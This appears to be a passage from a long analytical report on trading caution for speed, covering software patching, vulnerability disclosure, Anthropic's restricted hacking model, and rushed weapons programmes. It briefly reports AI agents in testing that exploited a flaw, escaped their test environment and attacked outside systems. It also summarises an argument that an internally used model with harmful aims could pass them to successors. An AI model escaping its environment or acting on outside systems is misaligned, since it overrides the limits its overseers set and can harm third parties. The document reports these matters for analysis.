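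The main weakness of this method is that a flaw is listed only after someone has been attacked. The median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalogue was five days in 2025, and the mean was 28.5, according to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways*. Some exploited flaws never appear there. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR, free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 healthcare providers. It then set up decoy systems running the software, and attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within a day. Almost four weeks later, none of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue, according to *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026). VulnCheck has an interest in pointing this out because it sells a rival source of information, but a clinic that relied only on the official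 list would have patched too late. Finding that its records server was reachable from the internet would have given the clinic good reason to patch sooner.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers a small file describing new attack techniques. The file made the program look for a twenty-first piece of data when there were only twenty, and Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights.

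This was a routine update, not a response to a particular attack, so the failure is weak evidence about whether an organisation should rush an emergency patch. It is more relevant to permanent exceptions made for speed. CrowdStrike tested new versions of its program thoroughly and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It sent out attack descriptions by a quicker route because attackers often change their methods. Customers who had chosen an older version of the program therefore got the new file at the same time as everyone else. A fault in the automatic checker meant to catch bad files let this one through.

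The quick route had no staged rollout, in which a supplier sends an update to a small share of machines, checks for problems, and then sends it to more. The crashes began almost immediately, so a short pause would have revealed them. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited two hours, only about 85,000 would have crashed. Nobody has suggested that a two-hour delay to this file would have let attackers do comparable damage. CrowdStrike later introduced staged rollout for such files and gave customers more control over when they receive them.

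### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. People suspected a common cause because there were so many failures in one week, and rushed patching was one possibility.

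The evidence for that is limited. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, described an indirect link with AI, in which organisations hurry to fix flaws that AI has found and the hurried fixes can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to this kind of patching, but outsiders can't easily check that explanation because the agency's systems are secret. It also does not account for the grounded flights or the failures at JPMorgan Chase and Apple. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

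A general warning that hasty patches can break things also doesn't show that haste caused a particular outage. To show that, investigators would have to identify the patch and a skipped test that would have caught the fault. Even then, the decision to hurry might have been sound. In the worked example, a company that installs untested patches should expect one in ten to go wrong, but against fast attackers it should still lose much less than it would by waiting ten days. Counting outages makes haste look worse than it is, because the count leaves out the break-ins that patches prevented, which nobody sees.

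### Testing quickly instead of not testing

Staged rollout also solves a problem with the 2002 advice to delay patching, which works only if other people install the patch first and discover its faults. Beattie and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that the delay would become much less effective if everyone followed their advice. In a staged rollout, the supplier decides who installs the patch first, so the faults are found without anyone having to be reckless.

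An organisation can also install a patch on its own machines in stages. It starts with a few computers that resemble the rest but whose failure would do little harm, checks that essential programs still work, and then moves on to larger groups, keeping a way to restore the old version. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* recommends staggered schedules for network equipment such as routers, so that organisations can fix flaws before attackers use them and still avoid interrupting business. When attacks are under way, the stages can be as little as an hour apart. Staged rollout cannot fully replace testing, because some faults take weeks to appear, and a malicious update like the one from SolarWinds may seem to work perfectly.

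The machines patched last also remain vulnerable for longer. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, an organisation can patch the exposed machines first, block outside access to the others, or switch off the affected service until its patch is ready. Beattie and colleagues left the last option out of their calculations because they thought that anyone who could do without a service whenever it needed a security update probably should not be running it at all. That is too strict for a service that an organisation can do without for an afternoon but not for a month, and an afternoon is often long enough to test a patch.

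## Publishing software flaws and giving defenders AI that can hack

Before anyone can patch a flaw, someone has to find it and decide whom to tell. The precaution at this stage is to keep the details of the flaw, or tools that are good at finding flaws, from attackers. People who want to drop this precaution argue that attackers already have the knowledge, so secrecy only keeps it from defenders.

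### Whom to tell, and when

Full disclosure means publishing every detail of a flaw at once. Its supporters expect that some attackers already know about the flaw, and that users who hear of it can at least switch off the affected program. They also hope that embarrassment will make the software's maker hurry. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and waits for a patch. A maker with no deadline can ignore the report for years, so many finders set one. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and then publishes whether or not a patch exists. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar 90-day limit, but if the maker releases a patch sooner, publication follows about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it.

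Deadlines seem to get software makers to fix flaws. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of public records, found that makers fixed 351 of the 376 flaws that Project Zero reported to them between 2019 and 2021. The Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for flaws and passes them on to makers, allows 120 days for a fix. In a sample of its cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Medians so close to the limit suggest that makers work to the deadline, although there is no comparison with makers who had no deadline.

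Publication also helps attackers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites a 2006 study by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, who found that attacks become more frequent in the short run after disclosure and after the release of a patch. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş found in 2012 that attackers had been using zero-days for 312 days on average before disclosure, so secrecy had not protected the first victims. But after disclosure, attacks on a flaw could increase by several orders of magnitude as more attackers learned of it.

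Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain that publication most helps moderately skilled attackers, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. The least skilled cannot use what they read, and the most skilled would have discovered it anyway. Someone who says that attackers already have a piece of knowledge should therefore specify which attackers.

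### How often two people find the same flaw

Fixing a flaw protects users only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Suppose attackers know 10 flaws in a program, and defenders search independently and fix 100. The defenders will have fixed about one of the attackers' 10 if the program has 1,000 flaws in total, and about eight if it has 125. In practice the overlap is usually larger, because attackers and defenders both tend to find the easy flaws first.

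The security researcher Eric Rescorla asked in 2005 whether finding flaws was a good idea. He saw no clear sign that years of searching had depleted the supply in mature software. If the supply is practically endless, each disclosure informs attackers and leaves them nearly as many flaws to find as before. A 2006 study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers audit it heavily, did find a decline. The question is still open. Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in the summer and autumn of 2026 as in 2025, with no sign yet that such flaws were running out.

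Researchers at RAND, a think tank, estimated in 2017 that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, somebody else has about a 1.4% chance of finding a given flaw during a 90-day wait, so the wait adds little risk.

AI appears to have considerably raised the rate at which different people find the same flaw. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws while the details were still private. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that more than one person reports "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws. In October three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The maintainers of Linux now ask people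 to treat any flaw they find with a language model as public.

Controlled tests have produced less dramatic results. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Anthropic's most capable hacking model. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. *HoF-Bench* (2026) used a larger collection of flaws that AI had discovered. Other models could find most of them again, but no single run came close to finding them all. The researchers had also supplied the files that contained the flaws, which made the task easier than it would be for an attacker who has to search a whole program.

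These figures measure different things. RAND studied a private stockpile, while Samba is a popular program that many people now search with similar tools. Still, if the true chance of rediscovery within 90 days is even close to a third, keeping a flaw secret for that long is poor protection. Bagnall points out, however, that AI also makes it easier to turn a patch or an announcement into an attack, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. Frequent rediscovery is a good reason to tell the maker immediately and shorten the deadline, but a much weaker reason to tell everyone before a patch exists.

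### A flaw kept for use against adversaries

Intelligence agencies sometimes find a software flaw and keep it secret so that they can use it, skipping the precaution of reporting it to the maker. They defend this with a version of the argument, saying that foreign agencies also keep flaws secret and will not stop if ours do.

The best-known case is EternalBlue, a hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency reportedly used it for more than five years. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that experts widely attributed to the agency, and in April 2017 it published EternalBlue. The WannaCry attack followed in May, disrupting hospitals in England and many other victims. NotPetya began in Ukraine in June and spread to companies around the world. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*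 (Nolan, 2026) ranks both among the most damaging attacks in recent history.

Microsoft had released a patch in March 2017, a month before the leak, so slow patching was also to blame. But if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had years to install the patch instead of weeks. The threat and independence claims were true, since foreign agencies do collect flaws and would have continued to. But the claims were irrelevant, because keeping a Windows flaw open does not stop a foreign agency from using a different one. The agency gained intelligence that may have been valuable, but that intelligence remains secret, so outsiders cannot compare its value with the damage.

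The United States has a procedure for making this comparison, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a White House charter published in November 2017, officials from intelligence, defence, law enforcement and civilian departments decide whether to report a flaw or keep it secret. They consider how many people use the software, how much harm an attack could do, whether a patch is feasible, how useful the flaw is for spying, and how likely somebody else is to find it. At RAND's rate, the chance of rediscovery over five years is about one in four, which an agency might accept for a very useful flaw. That figure leaves out theft, which is how criminals got EternalBlue. The process also has exceptions, for instance when a supplier has sold the government a flaw on condition of secrecy. The public cannot check individual decisions.

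### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software first. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more organisations on 2 June.

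Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model independently and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done this, although nobody was defending the network.

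Anthropic accepted part of the argument. It expected other companies to build equally capable models soon, and concluded that defenders should repair their software before then.

Finding flaws was much faster than fixing them. In the first month, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers. They had patched 75, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. After almost five months, Garrity (2026) went through the company's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Less than a tenth of the ledger's 26,153 suspected flaws had reached a maintainer, and 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic's dashboard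 showed 421.

The next table compares what happened to reports from different programmes, using records that Lbath and colleagues collected. Big Sleep is a Google AI system that looks for flaws.

| Reports to outside maintainers | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| Anthropic, checked by a security firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
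| Anthropic, sent without a full check, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

A small number of carefully chosen reports seems to lead to fixes far more reliably than thousands at once, although some of Anthropic's reports were recent and the programmes differ in how many of their findings were real and serious. Three companies that used AI on their own code, which they could repair themselves, also shipped many times more fixes than before.

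Mosk has the best evidence on whether Glasswing made its partners safer. He compared 13 American partners that had access to the model with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The partners more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix flaws that outsiders reported. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%.

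That fall probably does not reflect a large drop in attacks. The number of exploited flaws did not detectably change compared with other large firms outside China. The share fell because the partners disclosed many additional flaws that attackers were not using. Those extra disclosures do not seem to have helped attackers much, but the counts are small and can rule out only a doubling of attacks. CyberScoop (2026) reported a similar result for AI-found flaws in general, with attackers exploiting 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the usual rate.

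### How much Anthropic was holding back

Restricting the model made sense only if attackers could not already do the same things with other tools. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. The group combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

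Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was much less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 average, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data that its maintainers had already checked with several other AI tools. Only one was a real flaw, and it was minor. The security company AISLE showed that small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised, though Nolan notes that AISLE gave them the relevant pieces of code. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

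The claim that attackers already had such tools was therefore much stronger for tools that find flaws than for tools that exploit them. Attackers need the ability to exploit flaws most, so withholding it had some value. Defenders can use it too, because a working attack proves that a suspected flaw is real and spares overworked maintainers from false alarms.

Some security experts and open-source developers wanted Anthropic to give the model to every defender, which in practice would have meant almost everyone. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on Schneier's website, made a more limited proposal. Language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular browsers. They are weaker on medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems, where an attacker with specialist knowledge could make up for the model's weakness. Fifty large companies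 do not have all the expertise needed to find the flaws in these systems before attackers do. The essay therefore called for controlled access for academics and specialists, independent audits and published error rates. This is a good answer to the claim that the model must go either to a few large firms or to everybody, although each new user adds some risk of a leak.

The partners' head start with Mythos Preview lasted about four months, until another developer released GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 produced complete working attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. Software makers typically need about four months to fix a single flaw reported through the Zero Day Initiative, and companies can then take more than six months to install a patch on 90% of their machines. Glasswing therefore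 gave defenders time to write many patches, but not enough for everyone to install them. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, expects attackers to find many of the same flaws before patches are in place. He suggests using AI to rewrite old programs in safer languages, which could remove whole classes of flaw, but considers it an open question whether this will work at scale.

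### Holding back release while development continues

Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that such a delay can do more harm than good. A company may use an unreleased model to build the next one. If the first model has harmful aims, or serves a small group of people, it can pass this on to a more powerful successor. Testing the successor before its public release would then be too late. Meanwhile, the public and most outside researchers know less about what AI can do, and the company's power grows. The post tentatively recommends delaying public release only if the company also slows development and internal use.

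This objection is mainly about AI systems taking control, or helping a few people to do so. It is weaker when applied to criminal hackers, who cannot use a model they cannot access, and the post concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The post also admits that releasing models early has a serious drawback, because competitors can use them to speed up their own research.

Delaying a model's public release does not protect outsiders from accidents during internal testing, however. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped from their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

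In May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Eighteen days later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. The US government responded with export controls that took Fable 5 off the market, according to *Locked Down*, an essay on Anton Leicht's website. The government accepted the release after Anthropic explained and demonstrated its classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous requests.

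Safeguards are a compromise between secrecy and unrestricted release. They let ordinary programmers use a capable model while making it harder for criminals to use it for attacks. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the safeguards out of it, and Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how much misuse any control on access had prevented.

### Why software differs from biology

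People have applied this argument to AI tools before. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Two students at Brown University built and published a copy to show that the delay was futile. One of them compared the delay unfavourably with the practice for software flaws, which people often publish only about a month after finding them.

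Shevlane and Dafoe think such comparisons apply conclusions from a field where defenders have unusual advantages. They ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, whether they could use it, whether defenders could find a remedy, and whether that remedy would reach everyone who needs it. In software, defenders can often do both. A maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, so publishing it once the patch is ready usually helps defenders more than attackers.

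In biology, there may be no remedy. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV after decades of work, and knowing how to make a new virus does not mean knowing how to cure the disease it causes. In such cases, publication can help attackers a great deal and defenders hardly at all. The case for publishing is stronger if scientists can develop a treatment quickly.

Other fields lie in between. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. The only complete fix was to replace the locks in every building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Many misuses of AI are hard to fix for a similar reason. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone, they exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which a software patch can't fix.

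Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. Each group can say this about the others, so all of them publish and nobody feels responsible. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The excuse assumes that rivals will publish regardless of what one group does, and a shared rule could make that assumption false.

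The advantage of software depends on patches reaching the people who need them, which was less certain in 2026 than when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Maintainers had a large backlog of unfixed flaws, and AI could turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers never receive updates. Publishing a flaw in one of these can be like publishing instructions for making a pathogen that has no treatment, unless the owner can disconnect the machine.

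## Weapons put into service before testing was finished

A software maker can often correct a bad patch within hours, but an armed force that finds a fault in a missile or a submarine has to take it out of service and rebuild it, and may need it in the meantime. Weapons are therefore a hard test of the claim that a shortcut does less harm than it averts.

Engineers normally show that a new technology works, design a weapon around it and test the design before building the weapon in quantity. Concurrency means producing a weapon while it is still being developed and tested. *Missile Defense* (2012), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, which checks federal spending for Congress, accepts that a little overlap is sensible. For instance, a factory can order slow-to-make parts early, once most of the development tests are done. More overlap makes faults expensive, because engineers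 who find a design flaw after the factory has delivered a hundred weapons have to fix all hundred instead of one prototype. Stopping a production line also costs money and loses suppliers, so officials are tempted to keep buying a weapon that has just failed a test.

### Two Soviet accidents

In 1960 the Soviet Union was behind the United States in long-range missiles, despite American fears of a missile gap. Its first intercontinental missile took many hours to prepare for launch. The R-16, its intended replacement, used propellants that could stay in the tanks for days but were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the strategic missile forces, wanted the first test flight done before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November.

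On 23 October, with the rocket fuelled on its pad, engineers found a leak and electrical faults. The safe course was to drain the tanks and remove the rocket for repair, which would have taken several weeks. The officials in charge had it repaired on the pad, still full of propellant, with scores of people working around it. The next evening, half an hour before the planned launch, an electrical device sent a stray command that started the second-stage engine, and the engine's flame burst the tanks below. At least 74 people died, including Nedelin, and some counts are above 100. The next R-16 did not fly until February 1961, more than three months later, which was a longer delay than the safe repair would have caused.

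K-19, the Soviet Union's first nuclear-powered missile submarine, joined the fleet in April 1961, five months after the first American missile submarine went on patrol. On 4 July, while K-19 was in the North Atlantic, a pipe in one reactor's cooling system failed. The submarine had no backup cooling system, so crew members went into the reactor compartment and welded one together. They prevented a worse accident, but eight men died of radiation sickness within weeks.

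Accounts of the cause differ. The captain, Nikolai Zateyev, blamed a careless welder at the shipyard. A retired admiral, Nikolai Mormul, said that workers first ran the reactor without a pressure gauge on the cooling circuit and strained the pipes at twice the permitted pressure. Either way, a careful inspection of the pipes might have found the damage. The rush had gained the navy two months' service from the submarine, which had to surface before it could fire. Replacing the reactors took about two years.

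In both cases the Soviet Union was behind the United States, which was not going to wait for it to catch up. The threat and independence claims were therefore largely true, but the shortcuts saved little or no time.

### Missile interceptors ordered by a deadline

In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the US Missile Defense Agency to begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles by 2004. Its interceptors are rockets that release a "kill vehicle", which steers itself into an incoming warhead in space. The agency met the deadline with five interceptors, but that model did not hit a target in a test until 2006. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* found that the rush put equipment in the field faster than planned, but that the agency delivered less than promised, overspent its $6.7 billion budget by about $1 billion, and could not verify that the system worked because flight tests had been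 delayed.

The deadline was a response to a forecast. North Korea had surprised American analysts in 1998 by launching a three-stage rocket over Japan, so it was reasonable to fear another surprise. North Korea did not successfully test an intercontinental missile until July 2017, so the agency turned out to have thirteen years for testing, though nobody could have known that in 2002.

In 2004, the agency committed to building an improved interceptor before it had finished testing the first model. It took delivery of twelve. The improved model failed its first two test flights, in January and December 2010, and an inquiry found that the design did not work as intended. According to GAO, a programme official expected repairs to the remaining ten to cost about $18 million each, or $180 million in all. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the design rose from $236 million to about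 $1 billion. Concurrency caused the repairs and the halt in production, but some of the extra testing would have been needed anyway, because a faulty design needs new tests whenever the fault is found. The improved interceptor was supposed to be ready in 2009 but did not hit a target until June 2014.

The same agency hurried a shorter-range system called THAAD, with a similar result. It signed a production contract in 2006, before the design was stable, and expected the first battery as early as 2009. Despite the haste, the battery was ready more than two years late, though THAAD has done well in tests since then.

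The long-range interceptors' record has improved slowly. A 2021 Missile Defense Agency fact sheet listed 12 hits in 19 attempts since 1999, and American Machinist (2023) reported another hit that December, making 13 in 20. With a 35% chance of missing, four interceptors fired at one warhead would all miss only 1.5% of the time if their failures were independent. Failures are not independent when interceptors share a design fault, and finding such faults is one of the main purposes of testing. In 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, GAO still considered flight tests "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists". The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has since concluded that the system can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

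Supporters of the 2004 deadline can fairly say that some defence was better than none, and that an enemy could not be sure the interceptors would fail. Those are good reasons to field a few interceptors of the first model, but poor reasons to build twelve of the next model before one had passed a test.

### The F-35 and the evidence from other programmes

The F-35 fighter is the best-known case of concurrency. Its backers expected computer modelling to find most of the faults that flight tests would otherwise have revealed, and did not rely mainly on the argument that adversaries left no time for caution. The Pentagon approved the first production aircraft in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. In 2011, internal reviewers had so little confidence in the design's stability that they called for serious reconsideration of the production plans. In February 2012 Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's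 acting head of procurement, called the decision to start production so early "acquisition malpractice".

GAO's auditors reported in 2013 that repairing faults in F-35s from the first ten annual orders would cost about $1.7 billion. That was only about 3% of the $58 billion that the Pentagon expected to have spent on the aircraft by the end of development flight testing. An air force that urgently needed the aircraft might think that expense alone worth paying, but the estimate leaves out the time that aircraft spend waiting for fixes. The problem returned years later, when the manufacturer installed new computers before their software was ready. The Pentagon refused to accept new F-35s with these computers for a year from July 2023, and then took them with software that was not yet fit for combat.

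Statistical studies have found less harm from concurrency than these cases suggest. In 1988 the Congressional Budget Office found no strong relationship across weapons programmes between concurrency and cost growth or delays. In *Cost Implications of Design/Build Concurrency* (2011), Birchler, Christle and Groo measured concurrency as the share of a programme's development money that Congress had authorised in the same years as its production money. They found that concurrency did not predict cost growth, and that very low levels of it might be more troublesome than higher ones.

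Both studies compare small numbers of very different programmes. Managers may choose concurrency when they already understand the technology, which would make it look safer than it is. Cost growth is also measured against the original estimate, so a programme that included repairs in that estimate shows no growth from them. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that concurrency always wastes money. GAO's examples come from audits of troubled programmes, where the worst effects of concurrency are likely to appear. The maturity of the technology seems to matter more than concurrency itself. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver quickly and within budget, and suggests that requiring mature technologies could make rapid delivery possible.

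### Armoured trucks for Iraq

The strongest case for haste is the MRAP, or mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicle, a heavy truck with a high, V-shaped hull that deflects explosions from below. American troops in Iraq mostly rode in Humvees, which are lower and have flat bottoms. Roadside bombs killed about 300 Americans in the first half of 2007.

Michael Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress how the Pentagon bought MRAPs so quickly. It used only proven technology, kept its requirements to a minimum and gave contracts to nine companies, buying at least four vehicles from each for initial tests. It dropped one company that could not deliver its test vehicles on time and another whose vehicles did not meet the minimum requirements. It then ordered thousands more before starting operational testing, in which soldiers use a weapon under realistic conditions. By May 2008,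 little more than a year after it awarded the contracts, the companies had delivered 9,121 vehicles.

The Pentagon ran blast tests near the start, because the vehicles had to protect their crews, and left the harder endurance trials and the tests against lightning and electromagnetic pulses until later. The postponed tests and early use showed that the vehicles were unreliable and handled badly off the road, and some needed changes after they left the factory. Having so many different models also made spare parts a problem. Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) describes a new MRAP in Afghanistan that stood idle for weeks because mechanics had lost one special nut. These problems were real, but much less serious than a failure to protect the crew would have been.

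Most of the delay came before the first contract and had nothing to do with testing. Marine commanders asked for better-protected vehicles in February 2005, but the Marine Corps decided at first that Humvees with extra armour would do, and 21 months passed before the first contract for mine-resistant vehicles (MRAPs). The first units were ready to use them 11 months later. *Tell-Tale MRAPS* (Lamb, 2017) reports that when the defence secretary, Robert Gates, proposed a crash programme, no senior official supported him. Cutting every test could have saved at most part of those 11 months, whereas an earlier decision could have saved nearly two years.

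### How many lives the trucks saved

Estimates of the benefit vary enormously, partly because they compare different things.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's MRAP office, 2011 | Attacks, and troops in the vehicles | Up to 40,000 lives saved: 10,000 in Iraq and 30,000 in Afghanistan |
| Pentagon, 2012 | Lives saved in Afghanistan only | More than 2,000 |
| Pentagon, 2008 | Casualty rates by vehicle | 6% in MRAPs, 22% in armoured Humvees |
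| Rohlfs and Sullivan | All deaths in each army unit in Iraq | No appreciable reduction compared with medium armour |

The Congressional Research Service's *Mine-Resistant, Ambush-Protected (MRAP) Vehicles* (2011) cites the figure of 40,000 lives saved and notes that some experts thought it too high. The figure is hard to believe, as fewer than 7,000 American troops had died in both wars by then. A year later a defence official admitted that it was overstated, according to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*. The new figure for Afghanistan was about one fifteenth of the old one. Gates replied that nobody could work out the exact number but that MRAPs had certainly saved thousands.

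The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan followed about a fifth of the army's battalions in Iraq from 2004 to 2010, and tested whether a unit's monthly deaths fell when it exchanged one type of vehicle for another. They allowed for differences between units, provinces and months. In infantry units, replacing light vehicles with medium ones, such as factory-armoured Humvees, reduced deaths at a cost of about $1–2 million per life saved, according to an essay of theirs quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*. Replacing the medium vehicles with MRAPs, which cost about three times as much, did not appreciably reduce deaths.

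Franz Gayl, a civilian scientist with the Marine Corps who had campaigned for MRAPs, called this analysis "incomprehensible". He told Breaking Defense that similar bombs killed four or five soldiers in armoured Humvees for every one killed in an MRAP. He also argued that MRAPs forced insurgents to change tactics and attack less often. Lamb adds that the economists counted only deaths and ignored the wounded, whose care is expensive.

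Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agree that a soldier whose vehicle hits a bomb is safer in an MRAP, but deny that this settles how many lives MRAPs saved. Insurgents may have switched to attacking soldiers on foot, and soldiers in safer vehicles may have taken more risks. Tank and cavalry units that received MRAPs also used more heavily armed vehicles less. A count of every death in the unit includes these effects, which a comparison of bomb attacks misses. It would also include any fall in deaths from the change in insurgent tactics that Gayl describes. Lamb is right about the wounded, but the casualty rates he cites in reply, 6% and 22%, do not show whether deaths and injuries moved elsewhere.

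The estimates in *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army's Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles* (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2010) are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit from MRAPs, even a large one. Rohlfs and Sullivan ran their calculation for infantry in seven ways. In four, MRAPs saved lives compared with medium vehicles, at a cost of $16 million to $424 million per life. In the other three, they saved none. The results also cover only army units in Iraq.

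If the economists are right, the Pentagon's mistake was about the alternatives to MRAPs, since a cheaper vehicle gave similar protection. More testing before the purchase probably would not have revealed this, because MRAPs did very well in blast tests. The economists say that deciding during a war is very different from judging in hindsight, and that they do not mean to criticise the Pentagon's decision.

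### A threat that people could count

Commanders in Iraq could easily verify the danger, because bombs were exploding every day and they knew how many people were killed and in which vehicles. If MRAPs could have prevented even a third of the deaths in early 2007, each month's delay led to about 17 deaths, though a sceptic could dispute that fraction. The planners of the American interceptors, by contrast, had to guess whether and when North Korea would have a missile they would need to shoot down.

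Using the trucks also tested them. Each attack showed how well a hull worked, and the Pentagon could change the design or move the vehicles elsewhere. An interceptor sits in its silo, so its owners can learn whether it can hit a warhead only from tests or from a nuclear attack. Fielding a weapon early is therefore much safer when its failures are frequent, visible and small than when its first real use may be its only one.

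Even a well-measured threat can change. Many of the original MRAPs stood unused in Afghanistan because they were too heavy, and the Pentagon had to add armour to a lighter model designed for Afghan roads after insurgents built larger bombs. The 2007 figures from Iraq were good evidence for buying thousands of vehicles quickly, but weaker evidence for buying nearly 27,000 at a cost of $45 billion.

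### The 2026 memorandum on military AI

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, a Department of War memorandum, applies emergency reasoning to a whole technology. It says that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". It treats delay as more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". It covers uses ranging from office work to battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

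The memorandum contains little of the kind of evidence that justified the rush in Iraq. It does not estimate how fast any adversary is moving or name any losses that the new systems would prevent, and it says the United States already has a lead to build on. It orders officials to measure deployment speed, use and effect on missions, and to base funding mainly on such results, but it does not require them to count errors or accidents. Hegseth had also cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by about half in May 2025.

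There is still a case for his approach. The models are commercial products that millions of people already use, much as the MRAP used proven technology. Developers can update software far more cheaply than they can rebuild an interceptor, and the memorandum calls for feedback from users within days. Early use with quick correction is probably the best test available for models that draft letters or search records. But when models are used to choose targets, a mistake can kill people before anyone notices it, and officers may not be able to tell afterwards whether the software was at fault.

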